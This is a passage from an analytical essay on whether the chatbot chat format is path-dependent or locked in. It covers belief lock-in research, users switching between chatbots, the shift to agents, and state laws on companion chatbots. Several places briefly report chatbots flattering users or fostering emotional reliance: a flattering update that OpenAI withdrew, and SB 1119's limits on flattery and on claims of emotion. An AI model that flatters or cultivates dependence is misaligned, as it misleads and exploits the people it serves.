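In AI research, "lock-in" has another meaning. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use it for beliefs that become dominant and hard to change. A chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. The users mistake their own opinion for independent support and become more confident, and the next version of the chatbot learns from their increased confidence.

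In one mathematical model, a chatbot and its users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion, and the weight each user gives the chatbot's. If the product is above 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. This happens with 100 users and both weights at 0.2, where the product is 4. If both weights are 0.05 instead, the product is 0.25 and the group reaches the truth.

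The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in WildChat messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. But when they followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically clear effect. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

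Beliefs could lock in even if people stopped using chatbots, because a search page with AI-written answers could repeat people's opinions back to them just as well. People could also keep using chatbots for decades without coming to agree. Evidence for belief lock-in is therefore not evidence that the chat format is hard to leave.

### Forces for change

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two forecasts of gradual AI disaster for including feedback that reinforces a trend but omitting feedback that slows it. An account of chatbots that included only the five feedbacks above would make the same mistake.

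Many people already use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 170 active users, of whom 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months and more than half had used three. The researchers recruited mainly through online technology communities, so the general public may switch less. First choices still seemed to matter, since people who began with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. The survey is good evidence against strong lock-in to one company, but it covered only chat services, so it doesn't show whether people are locked in to chatbots in general.

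Paid use is moving towards agents, which is more relevant to the format. Coding agents, which already sell well, can work for a long time on one instruction. Their users need to inspect files and check results, which isn't easy in a column of messages. If conversation were firmly locked in, companies would have struggled to sell programmers anything else. But people still instruct agents in ordinary language, so this is a move away from the chat window more than from dialogue.

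AI also makes new interfaces cheaper to build, which reduces the text box's original advantage. Models can now write the kind of interactive page that raters in Chen and colleagues' experiment usually preferred to a chat reply. Zhu and colleagues suggest sliders for emotional tone, so that a person who wants support doesn't have to describe the tone in writing. But people can't get used to a page that is new for each question the way they can to a chat box that always looks the same.

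### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. Companies must disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The original law also required companies to remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

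On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a much stricter law also called Adam's Law. It replaces the earlier rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most of the new duties starting on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's chatbot must not, by default, use earlier conversations in later ones, with some allowance for 16- and 17-year-olds. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions or a special relationship with the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery.

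SB 1119 restricts memory and affective design but not the chat format. It could also affect adults, because a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections for children. Its definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that have a natural-language interface, give human-like replies, and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

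Other states have passed similar laws. New York's took effect in November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. FPF's *The Rest of the West* explains that the Oregon and Washington laws also limit techniques for keeping users engaged. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that it could easily cover a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty.

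A company could avoid these definitions by making its product less human-like, so the laws give it some reason to sell an impersonal tool. But most will probably find it easier to check ages and keep a warm chatbot for adults. National policy could also move away from such laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that while Newsom was considering the last of the year's bills, leading AI executives met President Trump to endorse industry self-regulation.

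### Could companies correct the design at a reasonable cost?

Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence differ in whether a better alternative was known and whether switching to it would be worthwhile. For chatbots, the answer depends on what people use them for.

When a company can't predict what a person will ask for, no known design is clearly better than a text box that accepts any request. For this purpose, chat is at most a case of first-degree path dependence, meaning that another design might have worked about as well.

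Chat has more serious weaknesses in complex work. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas, while a chatbot combines the intermediate steps into one answer. For editing, an alternative to chat called DirectGPT saved an average of 61 seconds per task. Someone who needed an hour to learn the new design and made ten such edits a day would recover that hour in six days.

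If that saving held up in ordinary use and companies still offered only chat for editing, this would be third-degree path dependence, an avoidable mistake. But the estimate that switching becomes worthwhile after six days is as doubtful as the Navy's estimate of ten days for the Dvorak keyboard, because it comes from a small experiment on tasks that mostly suited DirectGPT. Companies could also profit from offering such a large saving, and products such as Claude Design already let people edit a result directly. The better explanation is that chat was a poor editing tool and companies are gradually improving it.

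Affective design is easier to change than the chat format. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed the model's retirement but didn't prevent it. The worst flattery was therefore inferior and remediable, but not locked in. Ordinary warmth is harder to judge because many people like it. An easy improvement would be to offer warmth mainly when people want it. Zhu and colleagues found that users' wording differed most from their usual style when they sought emotional support, so a chatbot might recognise these requests.

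The lack of a common format for chatbot memories may be the best candidate for an avoidable loss. Users would gain if they could take their history anywhere, but the company with the most users has the least reason to help them leave. This resembles the case of the British coal wagons, where the people who could solve the problem lacked the incentive. Import tools reduce the loss, and a legal duty to provide usable exports could reduce it further, though nobody has yet measured how large it is.

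Even if every user could leave chatbots tomorrow, harm to other people could justify regulation. Ghosh and colleagues discuss one such group, the victims of fake sexual images.

Second-degree path dependence is the hardest kind to rule out. Another design might have become better than chat if companies had spent as much on it since 2022, but nobody could have known that at the time. There is no finished alternative to test, as with the nuclear reactors that engineers never developed. But AI can now build interfaces cheaply, so small companies can try designs that only a large one could have afforded in 2022.
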